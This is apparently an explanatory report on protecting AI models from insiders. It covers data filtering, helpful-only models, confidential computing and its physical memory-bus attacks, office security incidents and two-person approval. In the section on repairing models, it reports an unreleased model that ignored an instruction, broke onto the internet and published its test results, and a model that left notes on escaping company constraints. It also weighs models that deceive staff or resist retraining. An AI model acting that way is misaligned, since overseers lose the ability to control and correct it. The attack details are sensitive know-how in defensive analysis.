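*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides some evidence on how model size affects resistance. It compares filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after it has learned it. At 1.8 billion parameters, overcoming the removal of individual tokens from the training data took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing a leading unlearning method. Filtering's advantage grew with model size, but with both methods, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative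 to the computing used in their original training.

Their results for filtering whole documents, as O'Brien's team did, are much less impressive. Overcoming this filtering took only 1.5 times as much data as undoing unlearning. The two studies used different models and measures, so this doesn't refute the earlier claim of a tenfold advantage. But O'Brien's team used the same learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) in all its fine-tuning attacks, and the re-evaluation of TAR had shown how much such settings can matter. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing knowledge during pre-training, tunes the learning rate when it tests its own method.

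A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on biology questions they had been designed not to be able to answer. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. For an AI agent that can search the web, supplied passages may be a more serious risk than fine-tuning, although a person with the same search tool could look up the information without the model.

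These scores call for caution. Choosing the longest answer every time would score 46% on the original biosecurity questions, so O'Brien's team removed those that other models could guess from the answers alone. TAR's jump to just over 45% in chat format might reflect better guessing as well as surviving knowledge. Scores above 60% are harder to explain by guessing.

Some developers already filter data in this way. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a biological model whose training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. It also describes an alternative technique that can produce two models, one of which keeps the dangerous capability for trusted users. This would be convenient for legitimate research, but an insider who wanted the capability would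 only have to obtain the trusted users' model.

Filtering a subject such as virology out of a model's training data protects against someone recovering that knowledge later, but not against every unwanted change. An insider who wants to give the model a political slant or a backdoor doesn't need the filtered knowledge.

### Refusing the developer's own staff

Ordinary work such as writing software, analysing records and drafting orders could greatly help a group trying to seize power illegitimately. In the past the group would have needed many people to do this work, and some might have refused. If AI systems did it instead, that obstacle would disappear unless the systems refused too. A developer can train a model to refuse such requests from anyone, including the developer's own staff.

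A model's refusal would be most useful against insiders who can talk to the finished model but cannot alter it. Even an imperfect refusal could force them to ask a colleague for another version, and the colleague might object or report them.

A model that tried to resist would still have to judge from text whether a request was legitimate. Mythos 5 mistook a real company's systems for a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real, so a model could accept an insider's claim that a real operation was an exercise. It might also refuse legitimate work, such as a test of whether it would help with a coup.

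There is also little reason to expect this refusal to survive retraining better than others do. It would be stored in the same weights as ordinary refusals, which Qi and colleagues undid with ten examples in their 2023 study. None of the tampering experiments described here tested this refusal specifically.

An insider may not have to retrain anything, because developers often keep helpful-only models for testing. These are internal versions without the refusals trained into the public model. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic had helpful-only snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview during its training. It used one in a trial measuring how much the model helped people with virology protocols, and used helpful-only versions to test the model's ability to run influence operations.

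A company's staff can use helpful-only models to get help that the public model might refuse to give. For example, a few employees could get help with a coup. Transformer describes the misuse of these models by people with privileged access as one of the biggest worries about internal deployment. A developer could delete its helpful-only models after testing to shorten the period of risk, but anyone with the weights and the means to train them could make another.

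### When the developer needs to change the model

If a developer could not retrain its own model, nobody could repair the model's faults, which is also the drawback of sealing a model in hardware. Developers often discover faults late, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they found that graders had seen their models' reasoning. Transformer reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use and brought it back after improving its safeguards. A developer in that position needs to be free to change both the model and the software around it.

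Fine-tuning removes a dangerous behaviour in the same way it installs one, so a general defence against harmful fine-tuning would also block repairs. TAR is narrower because it tries to block only the recovery of chosen knowledge. But models trained with it give garbled answers about ordinary biology, which shows how hard it is to keep such a defence from affecting other knowledge.

Data filtering causes less conflict. If a developer later wants trusted users to have the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model consult a restricted database for them. The weights would stay the same, and the developer could withdraw access at any time. Mistakes in the filter would be more expensive to fix, because the developer might have to repeat much of the training. *DETER* also cites evidence that safeguards generally last longer when developers add them earlier in training,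 so developers have to choose the most durable ones before seeing how the finished model behaves.

Openly refusing a task from the developer's staff is much safer than resisting correction. If a model declines to help with a coup, its developer can still inspect it, retrain it or shut it down. If the refusal is a mistake, staff lose some time and can do the work another way. A model that lied to staff or sabotaged their work because it thought they were acting illegitimately could do serious damage if it was wrong.

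Even a small error rate would matter. Suppose staff make a million requests a year on sensitive subjects, ten of them are part of a real plot to seize power, and the model misjudges one legitimate request in a thousand. If it refused whenever it suspected a plot, it would wrongly refuse about 1,000 requests, which would be a nuisance. If it responded with sabotage, it would damage about 1,000 pieces of legitimate work to stop at most ten bad ones. These numbers are invented, but legitimate requests will almost certainly far outnumber attempts to seize power.

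Critics could also worry that a model trained to distrust its developer in one situation would do so in others. Anthropic's experiment with flawed training environments showed that a lesson learned on one kind of task can affect behavior on others, although that lesson was about cheating rather than distrust. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. The report doesn't link those notes to training a model to refuse insiders, but they help explain why a developer would hesitate to make any model harder to correct.

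On balance, it seems worth training a model to refuse openly, but training it to resist retraining seems too dangerous unless that resistance is limited to narrow kinds of knowledge. A developer that takes this approach can still repair its model, but it needs safeguards outside the model to keep the wrong people away from the weights.

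## How much protection does physical distance give?

Keeping people away from the machines would have prevented none of the four insider incidents described earlier. The people behind the Grok edits, the interference at ByteDance and the deletion in Beijing all worked through software, and Wang's command would have worked just as well from another building. Distance helps against a narrower set of attacks, in which someone bypasses the software.

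An administrator who logs in from a desk has to go through programs that check who they are and record what they do. Someone standing next to the server can avoid those programs by removing a drive, swapping a part or attaching a device. Someone in the same office as the people who run an AI system can also overhear a meeting, read a screen or find a laptop that a release engineer has left unlocked.

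Many people have this kind of access. Data-centre technicians routinely open machines to replace failed parts. Hardware suppliers and repair firms handle the equipment before it arrives or after it leaves, when the owner's locks don't protect it. Office staff may never see a server, but they work alongside people who can change the model. Cleaners and guards enter rooms when nobody else is there. Visitors usually have the least time and are escorted. A cleaner probably couldn't tamper with a server unaided, but could carry in a device that somebody else prepared.

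Encrypting the drives deals with the simplest of these threats, since a technician who takes a drive away can't read or usefully edit its contents. But a machine has to decrypt a model's weights to run the model, and an administrator of an ordinary server can then read or change the weights in memory.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. *TEE.fail*, Georgia Tech's summary of research on the technology's weaknesses, explains that Intel, AMD and Nvidia have built it into server hardware to protect whole virtual machines or GPUs, even from an attacker who fully controls the system's software. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and one server can run many of them.

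1. The processor sets aside a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment (TEE), for one virtual machine. The server's administrator can start or stop that machine but can't look inside it.
2. The processor encrypts everything the protected area writes to main memory, using a key that stays on the chip. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.
3. While the virtual machine is starting, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it has loaded.
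4. The hardware signs that hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This is the attestation described earlier.
5. The developer's key server verifies the signature and looks for the hash on a list of approved software. If it is there, the key server sends the key that unlocks the weights.
6. The approved software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and passes them to a GPU that has gone through a similar check.

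According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can serve each other, Nvidia's version is mainly for running models on rented servers. A developer can put its model on a cloud provider's machines without the provider seeing the model or its users' conversations.

The same arrangement protects the software's integrity. If an administrator alters the software before it starts, the hash changes and the key server withholds the weights. If the administrator tries to alter it afterwards, the processor blocks the attempt. This protection is much stronger than a rule against altering the software.

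Confidential computing has limits even when the hardware works perfectly. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, points out that the technology protects the environment, not the program running inside it. Like a signature check, the technology would let through a model that an insider had poisoned before approval, or an altered program that someone had added to the approved list.

### Three attacks on the protected area

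In 2025 two research teams published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeat this protection. In each, the attacker attaches a device that intercepts traffic between the processor and its memory.

The three attacks exploit the same property of the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current designs always turn the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled output, as long as the key stays the same. An attacker who recognises repeated outputs can work out what some of them stand for without breaking the encryption. Intel's response to the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), compares the resulting matches to a dictionary that translates scrambled data back into the original.

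| Attack | Memory it targets | Protected areas affected | Approximate equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4, the older type | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors, and AMD SEV-SNP | $50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer type | Intel's protected areas on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, AMD SEV-SNP, and the attestation of Nvidia GPUs | Under $1,000 |

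The cost figures come from the researchers themselves and cover equipment but not the expertise needed to use it. Even so, the equipment is cheap enough that its price would not deter a technician with a grievance, let alone a government that had recruited one.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. Battering RAM also interferes with it by making several memory addresses point to the same physical location, which makes it the most direct threat to integrity of the three. According to the paper, an attacker could use this technique to corrupt protected data or replace it with an older copy.

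TEE.fail threatens integrity less directly. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers used it to extract private signing keys, even with AMD's extra protection against this kind of observation switched on. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. Someone who has stolen an attestation key can sign a false record of which software a machine is running. A server running altered software could then present the record of an approved server and receive the weights from the key server, and an owner checking remotely would see nothing wrong.

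A thief might not have to enter the data centre. If the key server accepts any genuine chip, the thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use that key to impersonate a guarded machine. A developer can reduce this risk by accepting only machines in its own inventory. *TEE Anchor* proposes a similar scheme, in which an organisation endorses particular machines to supplement the manufacturer's attestation.

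*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post on the use of TEEs in blockchains, says the equipment for TEE.fail fits in a briefcase and the attack takes 15 minutes, though that presumably leaves out a lot of preparation. The researchers who demonstrated TEE.fail needed administrator rights on the machine as well as physical access, so a data centre technician without a login would need an accomplice or a stolen password. A company can make the attack harder by not giving the same people both kinds of access.

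The Hacker News found no evidence in October 2025 that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is mildly reassuring, but a technician who attached a device during a repair and then removed it would leave few signs. Most criminals have easier ways to steal or change data.

### Who has to guard the hardware

AMD's notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its product. Intel took the same position on all three attacks.

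*AMD SEV-SNP* defends the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model, saying that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" it. That is right as a description of what AMD promised. The attacks showed that the product doesn't withstand an attacker with physical access to a running machine, as the company had said in advance.

The threat model does look strange from the point of view of someone worried about insiders. It distrusts the cloud company's administrators, and technicians who can only reach machines that are switched off. But it trusts the cloud company not to attack the hardware while it is running. One employer usually pays all of these people, and they may share a canteen. A developer that rents confidential servers therefore still depends on the cloud company's staff, though on fewer of them. If 2,000 people could log in to a server remotely and 40 could reach its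 rack, the technology would reduce the number the developer has to trust from 2,000 to 40. (The figures are invented, but the proportion seems plausible for a large company.)

Physical protection weakened partly because of the move to bigger machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues' conference poster on the attack, *TEE.fail* (2026), describes a shift from small protected areas on PC hardware to whole virtual machines on server processors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that designers accepted weaker physical protection in return for very low overhead, which let them protect terabytes of memory. Large AI models need a lot of memory, so AI companies benefited from that decision but also inherited the weaker physical protection.

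According to *TEE Anchor*, a proper repair would mean changing the encryption engine inside the processor, so owners can't fix existing servers with an update. *TEE.fail* suggested software defences but expected them to be expensive. *TEE Anchor* still described the repeating encryption as the current design in September 2026, and *AMD SEV-SNP* still left physical attacks outside the threat model in August.

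The job therefore falls to whoever runs the building. The forum post on blockchain uses argues that this is acceptable for most purposes, because a random attacker can't walk into one of Google's data centres and attach devices. It also accepts that a brief visit by an insider would be enough, so a locked door does little to protect against a technician who has the key.

### Locks, seals and inspections

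A data centre can put its most sensitive servers in locked racks or cages, point cameras at them, and require an escort for suppliers and repair staff. The camera recordings, like logs, should go to people who don't work in the server hall.

A tamper-evident enclosure may have a seal that breaks or a switch that records each opening. Some enclosures also erase the cryptographic keys inside when anyone breaks in. These protections work well for a small sealed module that holds keys, but they are harder to use on an AI server, which needs constant airflow for cooling and regular repairs.

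Repairs also make a broken seal hard to interpret. If a company has 20,000 servers and its technicians open 5% of them for repairs each year, that makes 1,000 legitimate openings, and a malicious one would look much the same. Somebody has to match each broken seal to a repair order, and even this won't expose a technician who tampers with a machine during a genuine repair. A colleague might catch the tampering by inspecting the machine before it goes back into service.

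Inspections are good at finding devices that stay in place but much worse at catching brief visits. If inspectors check a server every 30 days, a device planted at a random time will sit there for about 15 days on average before they find it, assuming they recognise it. But if a technician attached a device for only 15 minutes during those 30 days, an inspector arriving at a random moment would have about a 0.03% chance of seeing it. Seals and cameras are more useful for catching brief visits because they can leave a record after the device has gone.

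Hardware can also arrive already altered. An owner can compare new servers with photographs and parts lists from the factory to look for components that shouldn't be there. This won't reveal a flaw inside a chip, and *AMD SEV-SNP* states that users have to trust AMD and the low-level software it builds into the processor.

Apple combined several of these measures in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to the design Apple published in 2024, administrators cannot log in to a running server, even to fix an outage. They see only logs and measurements whose contents Apple specified in advance. The servers run only software that Apple has signed, and Apple records each release in a public log that accepts additions but not deletions. A user's phone encrypts its request so that only servers running a listed release can read it.

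Apple says it also protects the hardware by photographing the components in high resolution during manufacturing, then sealing each server and activating a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. The server gets a certificate only after these checks, and phones will not send data to a server without one.

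Apple's stated aim was privacy, but an administrator who can't log in to a running server also can't change its filters or weights. The drawback is that staff can't log in to investigate a fault, as they normally would. Apple's engineers can still alter the next release, although outsiders could see from the public log that there was a new one. Because Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the checks, users rely on it at nearly every stage. Most AI developers buy their chips from another company and would struggle to copy the whole arrangement.

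### The recorder behind the television

Offices are harder to close off than server halls, because hundreds of people have a good reason to be there. On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid a recorder in an executive meeting room in San Francisco. The case concerns secrets, and nobody has accused him of altering a model. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

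OpenAI's staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that they found it during a routine check. The company concluded that someone had put it there around 28 September. The model sold for $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*.

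The room had no camera at the time, so no footage shows anyone installing the recorder. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that other cameras had captured Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September. He was not authorized to enter it or attend meetings there. But employees routinely walk past rooms, so this footage alone would prove little.

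OpenAI then put a camera in the room. It filmed Alfozan entering on 5 October and checking behind the television, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Later that day, security staff found a second, similar recorder in a bag he had left unattended elsewhere in the building. The Korea Times reports that the bag also contained his wallet and identification.

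The Los Angeles Times reports that only executives and their assistants could book the room, but a booking rule doesn't keep people out when the room is empty. If the door had a lock, it didn't stop Alfozan on 5 October, although by then OpenAI's security team may have wanted to see what he would do.

Software records helped investigators where the building's cameras had not. Prosecutors say Alfozan had asked one of the company's tools about its buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. OpenAI says it also used its AI models to work out what the recorder was and who planted it. It has not explained how, so it is hard to judge how much they helped.

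The routine check found the recorder quickly if it had been in place for only two days, but the other evidence is less reassuring. In November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). Antena 3 reports more than 160 hours of recordings in total. A recorder installed on 28 September and found on 30 September could have captured at most 72 hours. If the prosecutors are right, most of the recordings came from earlier placements or other devices, which OpenAI's checks missed.

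Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. On 19 October, a judge ordered him held because he might flee. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors pointed to his one-way ticket to Riyadh and his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. His lawyer replied that Alfozan had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November.

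The government later made more modest claims. On 27 October a grand jury indicted Alfozan for intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, but not for espionage or trade-secret theft. In November, prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed either of those offences or acted for a foreign government, though one told the court that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. On 24 November the same judge, Alex Tse, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

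For someone defending an AI system, the weakness in the building's security matters more than Alfozan's motive. If the allegations are true, an employee with no special access entered a restricted room, attached a device to the equipment in it and left without anyone noticing. Unlike a television in a meeting room, a workstation that an engineer uses to approve new versions of a model can be used to change that model, and a company that guards its server hall carefully may leave that workstation in an open-plan office.

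### A badge without its owner

Google's entry system had a different weakness. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* describes the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, the engineer later sentenced to prison. Prosecutors alleged that in December 2023, while Ding was in China, he let a colleague scan his badge at the entrance to a Google building, which made it look as if he was at work.

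The badge did not help Ding take any files, because the indictment dated his last upload to May 2023, seven months earlier. Over the year before that upload, he had allegedly used the access Google gave him for his job to copy more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors said he also disguised some of the copies to get them past the software that was supposed to stop data leaving the company. Locks on the building could not have stopped this, because the files were on a network he was entitled to use.

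The scan put a false entry in a record that security staff might rely on. A company can compare badge records with logins to find accounts in use on office computers when their owners haven't badged into the building. A colleague with a borrowed badge defeats that check. The false record could also mislead an investigation into tampering by placing an innocent person near a server or giving a guilty person an alibi. At ByteDance, login records narrowed the search to two people, and investigators would want to be sure that such records identified the right people.

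A guard who compares faces with photographs would make this harder, as would a gate that admits one person at a time and checks a fingerprint. Both cost more than a badge reader, and employees may reasonably object to giving their employer their fingerprints. A company could limit these checks to the server hall and the rooms where staff approve changes to a model, and accept less reliable badge records elsewhere in the building.

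## What do access limits, approvals and staff checks stop?

An engineer who enters the building with her own badge and logs in with her own account has passed every physical check. What she can then do to a model depends on her account's permissions and whose approval she needs.

Security engineers start from the principle of least privilege, under which people hold only the permissions their jobs require. For example, someone who writes system prompts doesn't need to be able to replace the model's weights. Standing access, which a person holds all the time, makes this principle harder to maintain because people gain permissions as they change jobs and rarely ask to have the old ones removed.

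### One change, from request to release

Suppose a company's assistant has begun refusing harmless questions about medication. An engineer has retrained it on some corrected examples and wants to put the new weights into service. (The procedure below combines common security practices and isn't any one company's.)

The engineer first files a request that names the model, the reason for the change and the hash of the new file. The system then lets her write to that model's release area for four hours. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting model weights from theft, recommends that nobody hold persistent access. Temporary access stops a thief who tries the engineer's password when she has no open request. It should also have stopped Wang in Beijing, whose old account still worked after his department had moved to other servers. It limits the damage from mistakes too, because she can't accidentally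 overwrite a model her permission doesn't cover. But she can still misuse her access during the four hours.

A second authorised person then has to approve the change. He can't read the weights, so he reviews the training examples she added, her changes to the code and the results of the safety tests. His approval applies to one hash, so she can't show him one file and release another. This step is meant to stop an engineer acting alone, whether she means harm or has misunderstood what her change will do. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the approval, for example with a command that forces a change through. Someone at xAI got past the review of Grok's prompt in May 2025, though the company never explained how.

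RAND's stricter standards require at least 24 hours between proposing and releasing a change to the code that controls access to the weights. The delay is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers and could otherwise propose and approve a change overnight. In this example, it would leave users with the faulty assistant for another day. If the fault were dangerous, the company could let one person switch back to a recent approved version immediately and keep the delay for anything new.

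Once the second person has approved, a signing service checks that the file's hash matches the approved one and signs the file. The private key stays inside a hardware security module, where neither the engineer nor the approver can copy it. A storage administrator who swaps the file afterwards would need that key to make the replacement look genuine. Attackers do sometimes get such keys, and RAND cites hundreds of malicious programs that used code-signing keys stolen from Microsoft.

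Each server recalculates the hash and verifies the signature before it loads the weights, so it will refuse a file that somebody altered in storage or that arrived damaged. A server that checks only signatures would still load last month's model if an operator picked it by mistake, because the signature on that file is still valid, so the server must also check a list of current releases. RAND wants software to enforce security rules wherever possible instead of relying on people to follow instructions. Its example is the millions of emails meant for the US military that went to Mali because senders typed ".ml" instead of ".mil".

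The same check should cover the system prompt, the filters and the software libraries, since ByteDance's staff reportedly found an alteration in a copy of PyTorch. RAND recommends that a company keep a read-only reference copy, or "gold image", of all the software that protects the weights, and frequently compare it with what is running. A mismatch may be an honest mistake, but the company still needs to find it, because mistakes also weaken security.

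Finally, a log records the request, the names of the engineer and the approver, the hash and the time each server loaded the file. Neither person can edit it. The log may discourage an engineer who knows somebody will read it, and it helps investigators afterwards, but it doesn't block anything. The people who administer the log shouldn't also be able to release models. A program can compare the log with the list of requests and raise an alarm when a server loads a file that nobody asked to release.

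### What a valid signature leaves unproved

Now suppose a contractor slips doctored examples into the corrected data. The engineer and the approver are both honest, but the approver reads only a sample of the data and sees nothing odd. The signature still verifies because it covers only the file, not the examples used to produce it.

The company can extend the record to earlier stages by signing the data as well. For each model, it would store the hashes of the datasets, the version of the training code, the starting weights and the name of each batch's supplier. Software companies have a similar scheme called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which documents how a program was built. RAND regards SLSA as helpful but far from a guarantee, because it doesn't rule out tampering with the source code or a malicious supplier. SLSA also doesn't cover the other software a program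 depends on.

A model's training data is roughly equivalent to a program's source code, so signing the data would leave the same gap. The record would show that the contractor's examples, including the doctored ones, went into training exactly as he wrote them. It would also be only as trustworthy as the machine that produced it, since an insider who controls that machine could add data without recording it. Repeating the training wouldn't reliably expose the omission.

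The record becomes much more useful once the company has caught the contractor. Staff can look up every model that was trained on his examples and return to versions that predate those examples. Without the record, they would have to suspect every model trained since he arrived.

### Fewer people and a second reader

Simple arithmetic shows how much these controls could reduce the risk. All the figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of how often AI companies' employees turn malicious.

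Suppose *n* people have standing access, and each turns malicious in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one malicious person is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Now add a reviewer who passes a bad change with probability *r*, and let each malicious person try once. Each person's chance of turning malicious and succeeding is *pr*, so the chance of at least one success is

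1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ.

The table uses *p* = 0.1% and *r* = 0.1.

| People with access | Chance that at least one turns malicious | Chance that at least one gets a bad change past the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Cutting the group from 500 to 20 and adding a reviewer would reduce the yearly risk from 39% to 0.2%, though a real company should expect a smaller reduction.

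Attackers can try again after a reviewer rejects a change. If a malicious engineer makes ten independent attempts, there is about a 65% chance that the reviewer will approve at least one, and the yearly risk with 20 people rises from 0.2% to 1.3%. Whether she gets ten attempts depends on how the reviewer treats a rejection. In ordinary code review, the reviewer asks for a correction and the engineer resubmits, so a failed attack looks like routine work. A company could count each person's rejected changes and ask a security specialist to examine any that would have weakened a safeguard.

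Habit also makes reviewers less reliable. Someone who has approved thousands of legitimate changes expects the next one to be legitimate. If *r* rose to 0.9, the yearly risk with 20 people would be 1.8%, nearly as high as with no reviewer.

Research on visual search suggests that reviewers may miss malicious changes more often when such changes are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools among other objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewing a model is a different task, so these rates won't carry over directly, but malicious changes are probably much rarer than one in a hundred. A company could submit harmless test changes with deliberate faults, both to give reviewers something to find and to estimate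 *r*.

The risk from collusion is harder to estimate. If people turn malicious independently, the chance that two or more of the 20 do so in the same year is only about 0.02%. But a malicious engineer can recruit others. Suppose she can persuade a colleague to approve her change one time in four, and otherwise faces the usual review. Her chance of success is then 32.5%, and the yearly risk is about 0.65%, roughly three times the original figure. The colleague need not know that he is helping an attack, since he may think he is doing a friend a favour.

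People at one company don't turn malicious independently, either. Suppose one year in ten is bad, perhaps because of mass layoffs, and each person has a 1% chance of turning malicious that year and no chance in other years. The average is still 0.1% a year. The chance of at least one malicious person among the 20 barely changes, at 1.8%, but the chance of two or more rises ninefold to 0.17%. Two-person approval is therefore weaker when staff share a grievance. Assigning reviewers from another team, rather than letting the requester choose, should make favours less common, though it would help less if the whole company were angry.

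The calculation also assumes that the other 480 people really have lost their access. If they still need changes made, they will ask the remaining 20, who may then get too many requests to read each one properly.

### Launch codes and a lock set to zeros

Operators can also defeat a control because it gets in the way of their work. A famous but disputed example comes from the US nuclear forces. In the 1960s, the defence secretary Robert McNamara oversaw the fitting of locks to Minuteman missiles so that crews could not launch them without a code from higher authority. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the code to eight zeros. By his account, commanders worried more about delay in a war than about an unauthorised launch, and crews had to check, as part of their checklist, that nobody had accidentally dialled in any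 digit other than zero.

The US Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, *Foreign Policy* reported in 2014. Read plainly, this contradicts Blair, but the statement could also be true if the code was set to zeros and never used to launch a missile. Outsiders can't settle the question without records the military has not released.

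If Blair was right, the lock was in place, and a test would have shown that it opened only with its code. It still didn't do what McNamara wanted, because the people it was meant to restrain controlled how it was set. Launching a missile still took more than one officer, so an inspector who checked only the two-person rule would have found it in force.

An AI company could end up in a similar position without anyone meaning harm. Reviewers who are tired of interruptions might give a colleague advance approval for anything labelled "routine", and the system would still record two names for every change. An auditor who only checks that the approval screen exists would miss this. A better test is to submit a change that the rules forbid and see whether it goes through. The team slowed down by the approval rule also shouldn't be able to loosen it alone. An executive who can waive the rule is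 a further problem.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report and arranged its recommendations into five levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the one before. The budgets in the table are what RAND assumes an outside attacker might spend on one operation.

| Level | Attacker | Budget | Examples of controls on people with access |
|---|---|---|---|
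| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Least privilege, limits on sharing accounts, a record of access |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Hardware security keys, logs that nobody can edit, training on configuration errors |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Up to $1 million | Insider-threat programme, no persistent access, approval by two people |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Up to $10 million | A 24-hour review period, logs protected by hardware, stricter staff screening |
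| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Nobody works with the system alone |

RAND first includes insider-threat programmes at level 3. It leaves insiders out of the threat model for level 2, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore meet level 2 in full and still have little protection against its own staff.

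Level 3 also limits how many people can work closely with the weights. It allows 100 people to run their own code on them with restricted output, 50 to use them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The experts agreed much more about levels 1 and 2 than about the higher levels. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible.

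RAND's report covers only theft and places the integrity of models outside its scope. Controls on theft restrict what leaves a system, so they may not prevent tampering. For example, one arrangement at level 3 lets researchers run any code they like alongside the weights, as long as no more than 400 kilobytes an hour come out. Copying a terabyte at that rate would take almost three centuries. But researchers can upload code and data without the same limit, and tampering may need very little data. The 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues would take up only about a megabyte.

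So a company can be well protected against theft but still vulnerable to tampering. Two-person approval, temporary access and protected logs help against both. RAND also notes that a company could extend its gold images beyond the software that keeps the weights secret, to protect the integrity of the whole system.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied RAND's levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It too dealt chiefly with theft and leaks. It identified 44 methods of attack, and experts rated how feasible these were for attackers of different abilities. They rated methods that exploit weaknesses in personnel and procedure as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. These methods included using exposed passwords, exploiting misconfigured systems, tricking employees and getting help from former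 staff. They require little technical skill because they depend mainly on the defender's failures.

The workshop had only 20 experts, one of whom specialised in AI research. They were also judging the theft of ideas, which can take only a conversation, whereas altering a model requires permission to change something. An exposed password or a former employee's open account can provide that permission, so companies should close old accounts even if they don't yet fear foreign spies.

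### Vetting, monitoring and support

RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary by Martin and Mercer, divides personnel security into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, measures taken afterwards, and the management that supports both. It also warns that little solid evidence supports many of these practices. The same is true of much of the advice in this area, including RAND's.

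Vetting an applicant's identity, past jobs and criminal record may expose a liar or someone with a history of sabotage, but it can't reveal a grievance that doesn't exist yet. ByteDance said its intern acted because he was unhappy with how his team shared resources, and he could hardly have felt that way before he joined.

RAND describes two further ways around vetting. Capable states can train people to look like strong candidates before they apply for sensitive jobs. Recruiters can also hide whom they work for. An employee who would never help a foreign intelligence service might help someone posing as a campaigner for openness, and RAND expects a story that matches the employee's own beliefs to work especially well. RAND therefore recommends repeating the checks every six months for staff with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Repeated checks could pick up new debts or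 a recent arrest, but probably not a belief the employee has kept private.

The most concrete evidence for watching people after hiring comes from a US Department of Defense study that RAND cites. It examined employees convicted of taking information out of their organisations. In almost 40% of cases, other people had noticed worrying or changed behaviour before the arrest. Better reporting might have stopped some of these employees sooner.

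The figure is less helpful for deciding whom to investigate. It covers only convicted people and doesn't measure how many innocent colleagues behaved the same way. Witnesses may also see an odd remark as a warning sign only after they learn about the crime. In the remaining 60% or so of cases, there was apparently no warning anyone could have reported.

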